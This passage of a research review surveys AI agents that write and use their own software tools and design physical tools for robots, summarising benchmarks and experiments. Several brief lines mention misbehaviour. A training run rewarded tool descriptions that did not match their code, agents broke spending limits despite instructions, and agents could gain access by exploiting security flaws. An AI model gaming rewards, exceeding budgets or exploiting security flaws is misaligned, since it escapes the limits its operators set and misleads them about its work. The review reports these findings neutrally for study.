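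3. A language model reads the procedure and the record, and writes a function. Its inputs are a warehouse, a time and some local settings, and its output is true, false or "no data", with an explanation.
4. The system runs the function on 100 to 200 past cases with known answers. The first version left out readings from the exact start of the five-minute window, and it failed six cases.
5. The model diagnoses the failures and rewrites the function, up to three times. One rewrite averaged over the full ten minutes. It failed fewer cases but no longer followed the procedure.
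6. The system stores the version that passes the most cases, under a version number. The alarm agent can then call it, and goes back to writing code if the function crashes.

Testing led to a rewrite of the belt function that fitted the known answers better but departed from the instructions. Kujanpää and colleagues trace the departure to ambiguous wording in the procedure.

They also measured how much each step helps by counting how often the model wrote a function that was right on every case in a separate set. Given only the procedure, it did so 75.7 per cent of the time. Adding the trial runs raised the rate to 84.9 per cent, adding testing and repair instead raised it to 89.3, and adding both raised it to 94.5. A smaller model with the same help reached only 65.8 per cent. In further runs with a different model, clearer wording and extra test cases raised the success rate from 94.5 to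 99.9 per cent.

### What the stored functions saved

With one model, the functions cut the median time per alarm by 42 per cent. The agent also wrote 6,225 tokens per alarm instead of 14,998 (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8 to 1.8 per cent with that model and from 1.7 to 0.8 per cent with another. Because the functions return short answers, the main agent could also call them directly instead of delegating to a helper. In a controlled test, this cut the median time by a further 62 per cent.

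Writing the library took about 800,000 tokens. The functions save 8,773 tokens per alarm, so by the break-even rule for tools, they make up for those tokens after about 91 alarms. They have been used on more than 5,000. The true break-even point is probably later, because a larger model wrote the functions and its tokens cost more.

The calculation also leaves out human work. Experts had explained the logic behind each question, and engineers had turned it into a program that produced the known answers for past cases. People had already solved much of the problem, although their program could not run on live data. A version of the system that used no known answers still produced a correct function 91.6 per cent of the time, so the human work may not be essential.

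A stored function can also go out of date. The format of one data source changed without notice, so that 75 per cent appeared as "0.75" instead of "75". A monitoring agent noticed because the function's results had shifted. People still review each new version before the alarm agent uses it. Kujanpää and colleagues have tried the method in only this application.

### Who benefits from whose tools

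In the warehouse, a large model wrote the functions and smaller models used them. An agent that writes its own tools has no stronger model to write them, and it may gain much less.

In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave five language models more than 750 tasks on test versions of an online shop, a forum, a map and other websites. The models could always click and type, and in half of the runs they could also call tools. The study used three existing agent systems. People wrote the tools for Hybrid-Agent, GPT-5-mini wrote those for WALT, and the older GPT-4o wrote those for SkillWeaver. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed without and with tools.

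| Model using the tools | Written by people (Hybrid-Agent) | Written by GPT-5-mini (WALT) | Written by GPT-4o (SkillWeaver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 26.2 → 42.7 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 30.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 → 31.2 | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 |

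Tools written by people helped every model, though by only 3 to 8 percentage points on a second set of tasks that relied more on images. Tools written by a model consistently helped only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them.

Lou and colleagues then varied which model wrote the tools while keeping the model that used them the same. On the forum, GPT-5-nano completed 17.5 per cent of tasks without tools, 24.6 per cent with GPT-4o's tools and 29.8 per cent with GPT-5's. GPT-5 completed 47.4 per cent without tools, but only 37.7 per cent with GPT-4o's tools. With its own tools it completed 48.2 per cent, or about one more task than without tools. They conclude that tools transfer ability from stronger models to weaker ones, but not necessarily the other way round.

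Tools can also make an agent's choices harder. Suppose a task takes six steps, with ten possible actions at each, so that there are a million possible sequences. If a tool does five of the steps at once, the agent needs only two actions, each chosen from 11, and there are 121 sequences. But if the agent has 437 tools in addition to the ten actions, there are about 200,000 sequences of two. That is the average number of tools per website in Hybrid-Agent. Language models do not search blindly like this, but they do have to read about the tools and pick one. In all three systems, tools generally increased the number of tokens used, and only WALT's reduced the number of steps. Agents left a large share of SkillWeaver's tools unused, many of which were too specialised.

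The study does not show that people are better toolmakers than models, because the tools also differed in kind. The human-written tools send requests directly to a website's underlying software, while the model-written ones mostly replay clicks and typing. The systems also started from different levels, since GPT-5 did better in WALT with no tools than in Hybrid-Agent with human-written ones. A fairer test would have a model write tools that use the same direct connection. Newer models may also write better tools.

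A model's skill at writing tools can also differ from its general ability. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a reinforcement learning method called SMITH to train a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to write and use tools. In half of the exercises, the model sees four solved examples of a puzzle and writes a function with a short description of its inputs. Its reward depends on how many of 16 harder, hidden questions the function helps to answer. In the other half, the model has to answer a question by choosing a suitable function from the descriptions alone.

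Tam and colleagues tested the model on ten kinds of puzzle that were not in its training.

| Method | Correct answers | Tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, reasoning in words | 55.7% | 3,206 |
| Small model, writing tools as in LATM | 58.3% | 174 |
| Model with 30 billion parameters, writing tools as in LATM | 74.1% | 405 |
| Small model after SMITH training | 79.9% | 100 |

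They credit the gain to training both skills together. A trained tool writer paired with a separately trained tool user scored 58.9 per cent, no better than the 59.4 per cent scored without the specialist user.

A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, also did better with the small model's tools than with its own, scoring 76.6 per cent rather than 70.2 per cent across 25 kinds of task. Tam and colleagues' result shows that a smaller model can learn to write better tools than a larger one. They did not report how the larger model did without tools, so it is unclear whether it needed any. Their result therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that tools help only weaker models, which Lou and colleagues reached by comparing tools with no tools.

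The training was also easy to get wrong. An early version gave partial credit to functions whose descriptions did not match their code, and the share of attempts with such faults jumped from 2.6 to 23.9 per cent in a single training step. The final method has been tried only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each tool is a single function, and most of the tests are puzzles with exact answers.

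### Cheaper tasks and newly possible ones

A tool can reduce the resources a task requires, bringing it within a limit it used to exceed, or it can make possible a task that the agent couldn't have done before with any amount of resources. Reports of higher scores often don't show which of these happened.

If an agent can already run code, saving a program it has written does not, in principle, expand what it can compute. General-purpose languages such as Python can express any calculation that a computer can do, so the agent could rewrite the program whenever it needed it. Tam and colleagues give the example of counting the ones in the binary form of 76,778,227, for which a one-line function returns the answer, 14. Storing that function adds an entry to the list of tools *D* and saves the agent from writing it again and perhaps making a mistake, but the agent could already get the same results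 through its tool for running code.

The saving in computation can still be enormous. An agent could find the largest number that divides two 100-digit numbers by trying every candidate, but this might take 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller, takes at most about 500 steps. An agent that knows only how to try every candidate cannot finish with any realistic amount of computation. Learning Euclid's algorithm changes what the agent can do in practice, although its computer could have run it all along.

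Storage also preserves the result of a lucky search. Suppose a model writes a correct function in one attempt out of 20, and a test can recognise it. An agent that stores the function makes about 20 attempts once, on average, instead of each time it needs the function. A weaker model might never find the function alone. Tam and colleagues gave their trained model's tools to a model with only 350 million parameters, and its score on the unfamiliar puzzles rose from 11.6 to 42.9 per cent. Those tools gave the smaller model outside knowledge, which it could not have gained from tools it wrote itself.

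| Reported gain | Kind of gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 does as well as GPT-4 with GPT-4's functions (LATM) | Cheaper | GPT-4 could already do the tasks at a higher price |
| Better answers to mathematics problems (CREATOR) | Cheaper | A model that can run code could write the same program for each problem |
| More items found in Minecraft (Voyager) | Cheaper | The stored programs combine moves the agent could already make |
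| Faster and more accurate alarm checks (Kujanpää and colleagues) | Cheaper | The agent could already write code for each check |
| More web tasks done with model-written tools (Lou and colleagues) | Cheaper | The tools mostly replay clicks and typing |
| More web tasks done with human-written tools (Lou and colleagues) | Mostly cheaper | The websites offer most of the same functions through their pages |
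| Better puzzle scores with fewer tokens (Tam and colleagues) | Cheaper | The model could run the same calculations without storing them |
| Higher scores for the 350-million-parameter model (Tam and colleagues) | Cheaper in principle, perhaps newly possible in practice | It might never have found the functions itself |

Tam and colleagues also report a gain of the second kind. Their small model, which can read only text, correctly answered 42.6 per cent of a set of questions about images. No amount of reasoning would let it see the images, so it needed software that could process them. Its own functions helped it use that software, but the new ability came from having access to the software.

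New access to data, equipment or accounts also extends what an agent can do. An agent can write a program to connect to Google Drive in minutes, but the program cannot open a user's private files without the access token. An agent's code cannot retrieve a measurement that nobody took or move a laboratory robot that nobody connected. Sometimes the agent can get access itself by opening an account, buying data or exploiting a security flaw. In those cases, the tasks that the access allows were already among those the agent could do.

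Access to money may extend what an agent can do the most, because money can pay for other kinds of access. Stein counted 47 public packages with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. An agent with one of these tools and a funded account could order parts or hire a laboratory, but without the account, no function it wrote for itself would let it do either.

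## Whether agents see when a tool is worth building

Engineers built a system to write functions for the warehouse agent at Amazon. An agent working alone has to notice that a tool would help and decide whether making one is worth the effort. Most tests of tool use don't measure this, because they give the model a tool or ask it to write one.

### Using, discovering and inventing tools

An agent can be good at using tools but poor at *tool discovery*, which means finding out, without being told, that a useful tool exists or can be built. It might come across the tool by chance while exploring, or *invent* it by working out what it needs before it has ever had one.

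Young children often fail to think of a tool that they are able to make and use. *It's not who you know* describes a hook task in which a child tries to get a small bucket out of a tall transparent tube with a straight pipe cleaner. The solution is to bend the end into a hook and lift the bucket by its handle. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* reports that only about 5 per cent of children under five and half of eight-year-olds manage it, even after practice at bending the material. Yet most four-year-olds choose a hooked wire over a straight one when offered both, and children who fail can succeed once someone shows them how to make the hook.

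Rooks do not use tools in the wild, but *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an experiment in which captive rooks made and used tools (stones, sticks and hooks) to reach a worm. The experimenters warned that the birds may have combined actions that had earned them food before, rather than inventing a solution.

*Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley, 2023) separated the three abilities in a simulation. An agent moves between two rooms and has to reach a reward in one of the surrounding rooms. A vertical tool lets it reach north, a horizontal tool lets it reach sideways, and it has to join the two to reach a corner room. The agent follows active inference, a theory in which agents prefer actions they expect to bring reward or information. When it started with a complete model of how its actions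 change the world, it used the right tool in the fewest possible steps.

Without that model, the agent had to explore, and it stopped exploring once it could reach the reward. If the vertical tool was enough, the agent never learned about the horizontal one. Even after it had learned both, it at first took about five steps in a corner room that needs only three, because it still had to find the joined tool by trial and error.

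Collis and colleagues then changed the agent to represent each tool by its vertical and horizontal reach. This agent built the joined tool, which it had never seen, on its first attempt at the northeast corner. At the northwest corner, it wasted steps on an action it had not tried before. When the researchers switched off its preference for new information, it took the shortest route there too, but the earlier agent still did not. The new agent had wasted steps because of its curiosity, whereas the earlier agent lacked the knowledge it needed. However, the researchers had chosen the two kinds of reach themselves, and an agent in an unfamiliar setting would have to find useful descriptions on its own.

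### Splitting success into parts

In July 2026, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *LOMEKWI*, tested whether language models discover tools. They named their study after the Kenyan site of the oldest known stone tools. It divides an agent's chance of success into four quantities:

- *C*, which they call curiosity, is the chance that the agent at some point holds the parts the tool requires.
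- *R*, or recognition, is the chance that it builds the tool, given that it holds the parts.
- *E*, or efficiency, is the chance that it completes the task, given that it has built the tool.
- *G*, for grind, is the chance that it completes the task without building the tool.

An agent cannot build the tool without holding the parts, so its chance of building is *C* × *R*, and its chance of building and then succeeding is *C* × *R* × *E*. Every other success happens without the tool. The total chance of success is therefore

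*S* = *CRE* + *G*.

Suppose *C* and *E* are both 0.9, *R* is 0.5 and *G* is 0.3. Then *S* is about 0.71. A second agent has the same *C* and *E* but builds the tool only a tenth of the time when it has the parts. It works so well by hand that its *G* is 0.7, which brings its *S* to 0.78. A test that reported only success would not show that the second agent builds the tool far less often.

*R* is called "recognition," but an agent that sees the opportunity and turns it down lowers *R* just as much as one that never sees it.

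### The locked-door game

In the game, an agent has to open every door in a vault within a fixed number of actions. Examining a door takes one action and drops one of several types of part, along with the key to a random door, which the agent may already have. Picking things up takes no actions. Using a key or combining two parts takes one action. One pair of parts makes a machine that can produce the key to any door in one action. The instructions say that the agent can combine objects but do not mention a machine.

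Take the case of 10 doors and 4 types of part. When the agent still lacks *k* keys, each examination has a *k*/10 chance of producing a new one, so the next new key takes 10/*k* examinations on average. Adding these up for all ten keys gives

10/10 + 10/9 + … + 10/1 = 29.3.

Opening the doors takes another 10 actions, for a total of about 39.3.

To build the machine, the agent first collects all four types of part, which by the same reasoning takes 4/4 + 4/3 + 4/2 + 4/1, or about 8.3 examinations. There are six possible pairs, so finding the right one takes 3.5 attempts on average. With the machine, each door takes at most two actions, one to get the key and one to use it. The total is at most about 31.8, and is closer to 26 because the agent also picks up some keys while collecting parts.

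Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues set the budget at 1.2 times the expected cost of working by hand, which gives 47 actions in this case. An agent working by hand needs 10 of these to open the doors, so it can make 37 examinations. The chance of finding all *n* keys in *b* examinations is the sum, for *k* from 0 to *n*, of

(−1)^*k* × (*n* choose *k*) × (1 − *k*/*n*)^*b*,

which comes to about 81 per cent here. An agent that builds the machine has at least 21 examinations to find the four parts, even if it has to try all six pairs and spend two actions on every door. Its chance of finding them in time is just over 99 per cent.

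This comparison favours building partly because it assumes the agent knows a machine exists. An agent new to the game wouldn't know that. If no pair made anything, trying all six would waste 6 actions, while finding the machine would save about 13. By this rough count, the agent can expect trying the pairs to save actions if it thinks there is more than about a one in three chance that some pair makes such a machine.

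### Larger models often built less

Ten models each played 180 games, with 9 to 11 doors and 2 to 4 types of part. Larger models generally won more games, but often built the machine less. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters built it less often than Qwen3.5 with 4 billion. The larger models were mostly better at collecting the parts and at winning once they had the machine, so the drop in building came from *R*. In a harder version where the machine takes two stages to build, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus were again much less likely than Haiku to complete the first stage.

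The pattern rests on few models. The charts leave out four of the ten models, including the 2B version of Qwen3.5, because those four built tools too rarely for a useful estimate of *E*. In the Qwen3.5 family, tool building therefore rose from 2B to 4B before it fell. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of the Claude models, so the study could only rank them.

The labels in the game are also artificial. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues used single letters for doors, keys and parts so that a model could not guess from its training what can be made from what. They had tested Opus in 40 games with each kind of label. It won 26 with letters, 24 with made-up words and none with random strings, which it could not keep track of. With made-up words, it also imagined rules and objects that were not in the game. In an ordinary workshop, names such as "motor" and "blade" would give an agent clues that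 it doesn't get in this game.

### Long division with unlabelled tools

The second experiment gave models a long-division problem and between 4 and 20 tools with names like "tool_k". Each tool had the same description, which said only that calling it might or might not help. A model could do the division itself or try the tools. Every call returned "no result". The researchers afterwards scored each run as if each tool in turn had been the one that gave the answer, so the discovery score is the share of the tools the model tried before answering.

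| Qwen3.5 model | Tool calls per problem | Discovery | Discovery when told that one tool works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 4B | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 9B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 27B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The overall success rate, by hand or with a tool, rose from 0.46 for the 2B model to 0.88 for the 27B model. The 2B model solved 35 of 180 problems by hand, and the 27B model solved 157. When told that exactly one tool could solve the problem, but not which one, the 27B model tried 5.6 tools per problem instead of 0.2.

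The 27B model's first result looks like a sensible choice. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Call or Not to Call* that a tool can add at most the points a model misses without it. A perfect tool could therefore have raised the 27B model's success rate by at most 13 percentage points, compared with 81 for the 2B model. If each model thought there was a one in five chance that any of the tools worked, the 27B model could expect to gain under 3 points and the 2B model about 16. The instructions also told the 27B model to save tokens. It searched once the hint made clear that a working tool existed.

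The same explanation does not fit every model. The 32B version of Qwen3 solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet its discovery score was only 0.06. The score rose to 0.85 with the hint, so the model could search but did not do so when it had the most to gain. The 9B version of Qwen3.5 called no tool on 80 of 180 problems even with the hint. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues blame overconfidence, though they did not measure the models' confidence. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. With reasoning on, these models might divide more accurately or detect sooner that they cannot.

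### When the tool comes with a description

Models often make the opposite mistake when they know what a tool does, calling it when they don't need it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on tasks that ranged from naming the capital of France to multiplying numbers in the trillions. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Asking the models to use tools sparingly usually cut necessary calls too.

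The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity from just before the model began to answer. The classifier could tell a task the model could do without a tool from one it could not in 89 to 96 per cent of such pairs. The researchers also used the classifier to choose the opening sentence of each answer, such as a statement that the model needs a tool. This cut tool calls by 38 per cent and accuracy by only 1.7 per cent. The models therefore had information about their own limits that they did not fully use.

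To judge whether a tool will help, an agent needs to know more than whether the task is hard. Wu and colleagues could predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed help, but they predicted much less successfully whether a particular tool would improve the answer, because that also depends on what the tool returns. When GPT-5.5 had to describe people, places and other subjects from real chat logs, it scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided for itself. With the best choice for each question, made in hindsight, it would have scored 0.94 and searched on only 39 per cent of the questions. Deciding whether to build a tool is harder, because the agent has no past results from the tool.

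### Building too soon

An agent that builds a tool whenever it can will also waste resources. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a sequence of 60 problems of eight kinds and let them build at most three tools. Each tool solves the current problem and all later ones of the same kind. Three kinds make up about 85 per cent of the problems, but the models do not know which. The best strategy is to build a tool only when a kind comes up a second time, because a model that builds one the first time it sees a kind may use up its three tools on rare problems.

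The study used the same sequences in four settings, from the simplest, where the models chose which colours of ball to collect, to the most realistic, where they wrote working scripts for number problems. The table shows what share of the models' choices to build or collect came the first time they saw a kind.

| Model | Coloured balls | Number problems, no code | Code required but not checked | Working scripts |
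|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited when they were collecting balls, but rarely when they had to write scripts. Wang and Xu suspect that training on unrelated coding problems, where a script is never useful again, teaches models to concentrate on the problem in front of them. They did not test this explanation, but they trained a smaller model to wait in the ball game, which cut its first-sight choices from 74 to 6 per cent. The habit carried over to collecting coins or arrows but not to number problems.

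Building at once lost many points partly because Wang and Xu made sure that a rare kind appeared among the first three problems. On such sequences, waiting for a repeat earns 43.0 points on average and building at first sight earns 34.6. For an agent that doesn't know how common each kind is, the two policies earn 37.0 and 36.7 in their simulation. The stronger evidence is that the models' behaviour changed with the setting although the best policy did not. Both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, and reasoning might have helped them carry the policy over from one setting to another.

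Wang and Xu also charged Haiku points for each tool. At a price of 24 points, a tool was worth building only if it solved more than 24 problems, by the same break-even rule as for the jig, and almost none did. The best policy was to build almost nothing and finish with about zero points. With a limit of three tools, Haiku lost 38.5 points on average when it had to write code. In the ball game, it waited longer to buy tools as the price rose, but it kept buying them and still lost 33.4 points.

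### Judging what is left to spend

To decide whether a tool is worth building, an agent also needs to know how much of its budget the rest of the task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run and asked the same model, at every step, to estimate how much more budget it would need or to declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining budget they needed more often than they overestimated it. A model's success at a task was only weakly related to how well it judged its budget, with a correlation of about 0.35.

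In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as likely after using 60 per cent of the budget, and mostly recognised failure only in the last fifth. Stopping whenever a model declared the task impossible still saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Some agents also leave useful resources unused. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hard questions that required web searches. With a limit of 100 searches, it made about 14 per question and answered 12.6 per cent correctly. When the researchers showed it a running count of its remaining budget, it answered 12.8 per cent correctly with a limit of only 10 searches, and 14.6 per cent with a limit of 100. However, *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found that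 when each tool call had a price, agents often broke a strict spending limit even with cost information in their instructions.

### Separating inability from unwillingness

An experiment could separate the two by changing how much a tool is worth while keeping the work of building it the same. The agent would have its reasoning switched on and would have to build a working tool. The task would be easy by hand in some runs and nearly impossible in others, and the tool might be useful once or fifty times. An agent that sees the opportunity and weighs it should start building near the break-even point, while one that cannot see it should rarely build, whatever the tool is worth.

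If an agent rarely builds tools, the experimenters could then tell it that a useful one is possible, as psychologists demonstrate the hook to a child who has failed. If the agent builds the tool after this hint, it had the skill but had not realised that a useful tool was possible. If it still fails when the task is impossible by hand, it probably lacks the skill. The hint may also suggest that the experimenters want the agent to use tools, so in some runs they should tell it the chance that a useful tool exists, such as 10 or 50 per cent. An agent that weighs the odds should search more when this chance is higher.

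Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues propose asking each model, before it chooses, to estimate its chance of succeeding by hand. A model that gives a high estimate, fails and never tries a tool has misjudged its own ability. Better information about its past results might be enough to change its choice.

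## Physical tools designed or built by AI systems

A physical tool needs a suitable shape and material, and someone or something has to make it, whereas a software tool only needs code that runs correctly. Robots can get physical tools in four ways, each requiring more knowledge than the one before.

| Way of getting a tool | What the system has to know | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Use an existing object for a new purpose | Which of its properties matter, such as length, stiffness or weight | Try the task with the object |
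| Join objects together | Also where they can attach and what load the joint can bear | Load the joint, then try the task |
| Design a new shape for people to make | Also exact dimensions and the forces wherever the tool touches something | Simulate it, then make it and try it |
| Design and make it without human hands | Also how the material behaves during cutting, folding or printing | Inspect the finished tool, then try it |

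Much of the evidence comes from simulators, programs that calculate how objects move and collide. A tool that works in a simulator may fail on a real robot, because simulators only approximate friction, bending and contact.

### Using an object for a new purpose

A robot that needs to pull a jar off a high shelf might use an umbrella. It must recognize that the umbrella is long enough, that the handle can hook the jar, and that the fabric doesn't matter. In *MacGyver*, Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested language models on more than 1,600 automatically generated problems that call for using objects in unusual ways. The set shares its name with Sarathy and Scheutz's formal MacGyver problem but describes real-world situations. Models and people both struggled with the problems, but had different weaknesses. Prompting a model to reflect on its solution step by step showed promise.

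Newer models still have trouble with this. *CreativityBench* (May 2026) uses a database of about 4,000 entities with more than 150,000 notes on their possible uses. Increasing model size soon stopped improving results, strong general reasoning did not reliably help, and step-by-step reasoning added little. The test predates Astra, which may do better.

A model can also name the right object without being able to work out where a robot should grip it. *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced RoboTool, which turns a request into a program for a robot. One component identifies the facts that determine whether the task is feasible, and others plan the steps, calculate the numbers and write the code. The test tasks included choosing a tool, using several in sequence and making one. RoboTool outperformed four other methods on tasks that required precise and creative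 tool use, but it relied on existing software to summarise the scene and find the points where the robot could grip each object.

### Joining objects into a tool

In *Tool Macgyvering*, Nair, Balloch and Chernova (2019) describe what they believe was the first tool built by a physical robot. They gave a robot arm some parts and a 3D model of a reference tool. The system compared shapes and sizes, looked for places where the parts could attach, and built a substitute. The arm built three tools this way.

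*Autonomous Tool Construction Using Part Shape and Attachment Prediction* (Nair, Srikanth and colleagues, 2019) started from the action the robot had to perform and covered a wider range of tools with less computation. *Tool Macgyvering* (2020) combined tool construction with the use of substitute objects. Georgia Tech (2019) reports that in the laboratory's 2019 work, people gave the robot a set of parts and told it which tool to make. The robot therefore did not have to discover that the tool would help.

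Parts with the right shapes can still make a useless tool if the joint between them is weak. Suppose a robot fixes a half-metre stick to a handle and lifts a 1-kilogram jar with the far end. The jar exerts a torque of about 5 newton-metres on the joint. If the joint is 2 centimetres across, its opposite edges have to resist about 250 newtons, the weight of 25 kilograms. Tape that easily holds the stick by itself might fail under that load.

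People often give language models part of the answer as well. *Prompt2Craft* (2025) has models plan how to assemble craft objects from parts, and its instructions include the hint that a hammer's head typically goes towards the top.

Robohub describes a system that builds furniture from a written request. One AI model generates a 3D shape, another decides where the components should go, and a robot assembles the object from two types of premade parts. MIT's *Robot, make me a chair* calls this an initial demonstration. It reports that more than 90 per cent of people in a user study preferred the system's objects to those from other methods, though this preference does not show how much weight a chair can bear.

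A particular robot may be unable to assemble a good design. *On-Demand Robotic Assembly via Differentiable Geometric Part Repair* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the shapes of parts so that the robot can assemble them. Earlier automatic methods changed designs at random and discarded those that robots could not build.

### Designing a new shape

In *Learning to Design and Use Tools for Robotic Manipulation* (2023), one trained program chose a tool's dimensions for a given goal, and another controlled the arm that used it. The researchers printed the tools in plastic on consumer 3D printers and tested them with a real arm, running five trials per task. The designs included an L-shaped hook and a U-shaped tool for retrieving a block. No single tool could do every task. The most versatile one failed at two tasks, both of which a different tool could do.

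That method needed a template for each kind of tool. *VLMgineer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, design both the tool and the movements for using it. The model receives a picture and a description of the task, along with the simulator's code for it. It proposes several tools, the simulator scores them, and the model alters or combines the best ones for the next round. When the task was to gather small balls, an early scoop let them bounce out over the top, and a later version had guard rails.

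VLMgineer designed tools for 12 simulated tasks. On a normalised scale, their average score was 64.7 per cent better than that of tools the model made from people's descriptions. On the four tasks that already had human-made tools, VLMgineer's tools beat those by 24.3 per cent. These results do not show that the model designs better than people do, because the three students who wrote the descriptions had five minutes to describe each tool and its use, and could not revise it after a test. The existing human-made tools also came from similar but different tasks.

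The first version of the work used only simulation. In the conference version, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that the tools and movements also worked on a physical robot. The project's web page, also called *VLMgineer*, shows three real-world tasks (gathering balls, lifting a plate and moving a ball) but gives no success rates.

In *RobotSmith*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which one model proposes a tool and another criticises it. The tool can include simple blocks and shapes from a separate text-to-3D generator. A search program then adjusts the tool's dimensions and the robot's movements in a simulator, testing 20 candidates in each of 50 rounds. The researchers ran eight trials of each of nine tasks, which included lifting a bowl, cutting dough and filling a bottle.

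| Set-up | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Robot without a tool | 2.8% |
| Tool from a library of existing 3D objects | 11.1% |
| Tool from the text-to-3D generator alone | 21.4% |
| RobotSmith without adjusting the movements | 5% |
| RobotSmith without adjusting the tool | 32% |
| Full RobotSmith system | 50.0% |

The models' first plans rarely worked without the search. A robot with no tool nearly always failed, even when the same search adjusted its movements. Outside the simulator, the researchers printed tools for holding up a phone and for shaping dough, and a real arm used them. The arm also made a sesame pancake with several RobotSmith tools. The researchers give no success rate for these real-world runs.

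A design can look plausible but fail because of how its parts interact. For the bottle task, the text-to-3D generator produced a funnel with three pipes, which disrupted the flow of water. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) finds that models good at visual 3D modelling are not necessarily good at designing mechanisms that work. In its simulated tests, structured physical testing and feedback about what went wrong improved results. *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of language models' designs for continuum robots, which bend along their length, completed the tasks. The designs succeeded more often at reaching than at grasping, which requires a better understanding of contact.

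Researchers have run measured trials on real robots for some narrower problems. *Lang2Morph* (2025) tested three printed robot hands designed with the help of a language model. In ten trials per hand, the hand designed for fine work did best at picking up cards, and the one designed for tools did best with a screwdriver. People chose which designs to print mainly from the model's ranking, and decided between similar designs by how easy they were to print and mount. *Tool-Policy Co-Design for Powder Weighing in Laboratory Automation* (2026) optimised a dispensing tool together with the program that controls it. The combination did better than a standard tool in simulation and on a real robot, across powders that flow differently. The tool's shape matters for automated laboratories because it limits how precisely any program can dispense powder.

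### From a bolt to a printed wrench

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Tool Design from Scratch via Behavior-Aware Hierarchical Optimization*, describe HOT, a program that searches for a tool's structure, shape and movements together. HOT uses a physics simulator to guide its search, with no language model. One of its tasks was to turn a bolt, and the design went from goal to trial as follows:

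1. People describe the bolt and the angle through which it has to turn. They also write a score for progress, with milestones such as approaching the bolt, touching it and turning it.
2. HOT assembles candidate tools from a fixed handle and blocks of three sizes. The rules allow about 1.3 million structures.
3. For each candidate, HOT searches for movements that turn the bolt. It picks the first 9,800 candidates at random, and then favours partial designs whose completed versions got further through the milestones. The 12,263rd candidate is the first to succeed.
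4. The researchers rebuild the successful designs in a second simulator and keep those that work most reliably there. This helps to remove designs that exploit a flaw in the first simulator.
5. HOT adjusts the shape and movements together. In one wrench-like design, the gap around the 6-millimetre bolt head shrinks from 1.07 to 0.49 millimetres deep inside the jaws, but only to 0.78 near the entrance. The wider entrance makes it easier to fit the wrench onto the bolt.
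6. People print the tool and mount it on a robot arm, which replays the movements from the simulation. The arm turns the bolt, and the wrench wobbles less than the version from before the adjustments.

A simple calculation shows why the gap matters. If a square bolt head of width *w* sits between parallel jaws with a total gap of *c*, the wrench can turn by an angle θ before the jaws grip the corners, where

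cos θ + sin θ = 1 + *c*/*w*.

θ is about 11 degrees for a gap of 1.07 millimetres and about 5 degrees for a gap of 0.49 millimetres. In HOT's simulation, the difference between the handle's rotation and the bolt's fell from 12 to 7 degrees. The tighter jaws may not explain all of this, because a second wrench improved by about as much with almost no change in shape, mostly through better movements.

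The simulator greatly reduced the manufacturing needed. If each of the 12,263 candidates took an hour to print, one printer would need 1.4 years to print them all. The search took 171 core-hours, or a little over an hour on the researchers' 140 processor cores. Choosing structures at random took a median of 766,123 candidates to find a success.

The real arm also swept balls into a dustpan, scooped up floating balls, and used a single tool to hammer in one nail and pull out another. Chen and colleagues do not say how many attempts these trials took. The arm replayed recorded movements, so it could not correct for a bolt in a slightly different place. Chen and colleagues suggest varying the task during the search to produce more robust designs.

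### Making a tool without human hands

In 2012, a robot at ETH Zurich made a tool from hot glue. Popular Science's *Equipped With a Hot Glue Gun, New Robot Builds Its Own Custom Tools* (2012) describes how it built a cup layer by layer, attached a handle and used the cup to carry water between two containers. The work took about an hour. The robot made the cup without human hands but did not design it. IEEE Spectrum's *This Robot Makes Its Own Custom Tools Out of Glue* explains that the robot did not do the planning and had no sensors to perceive its surroundings.

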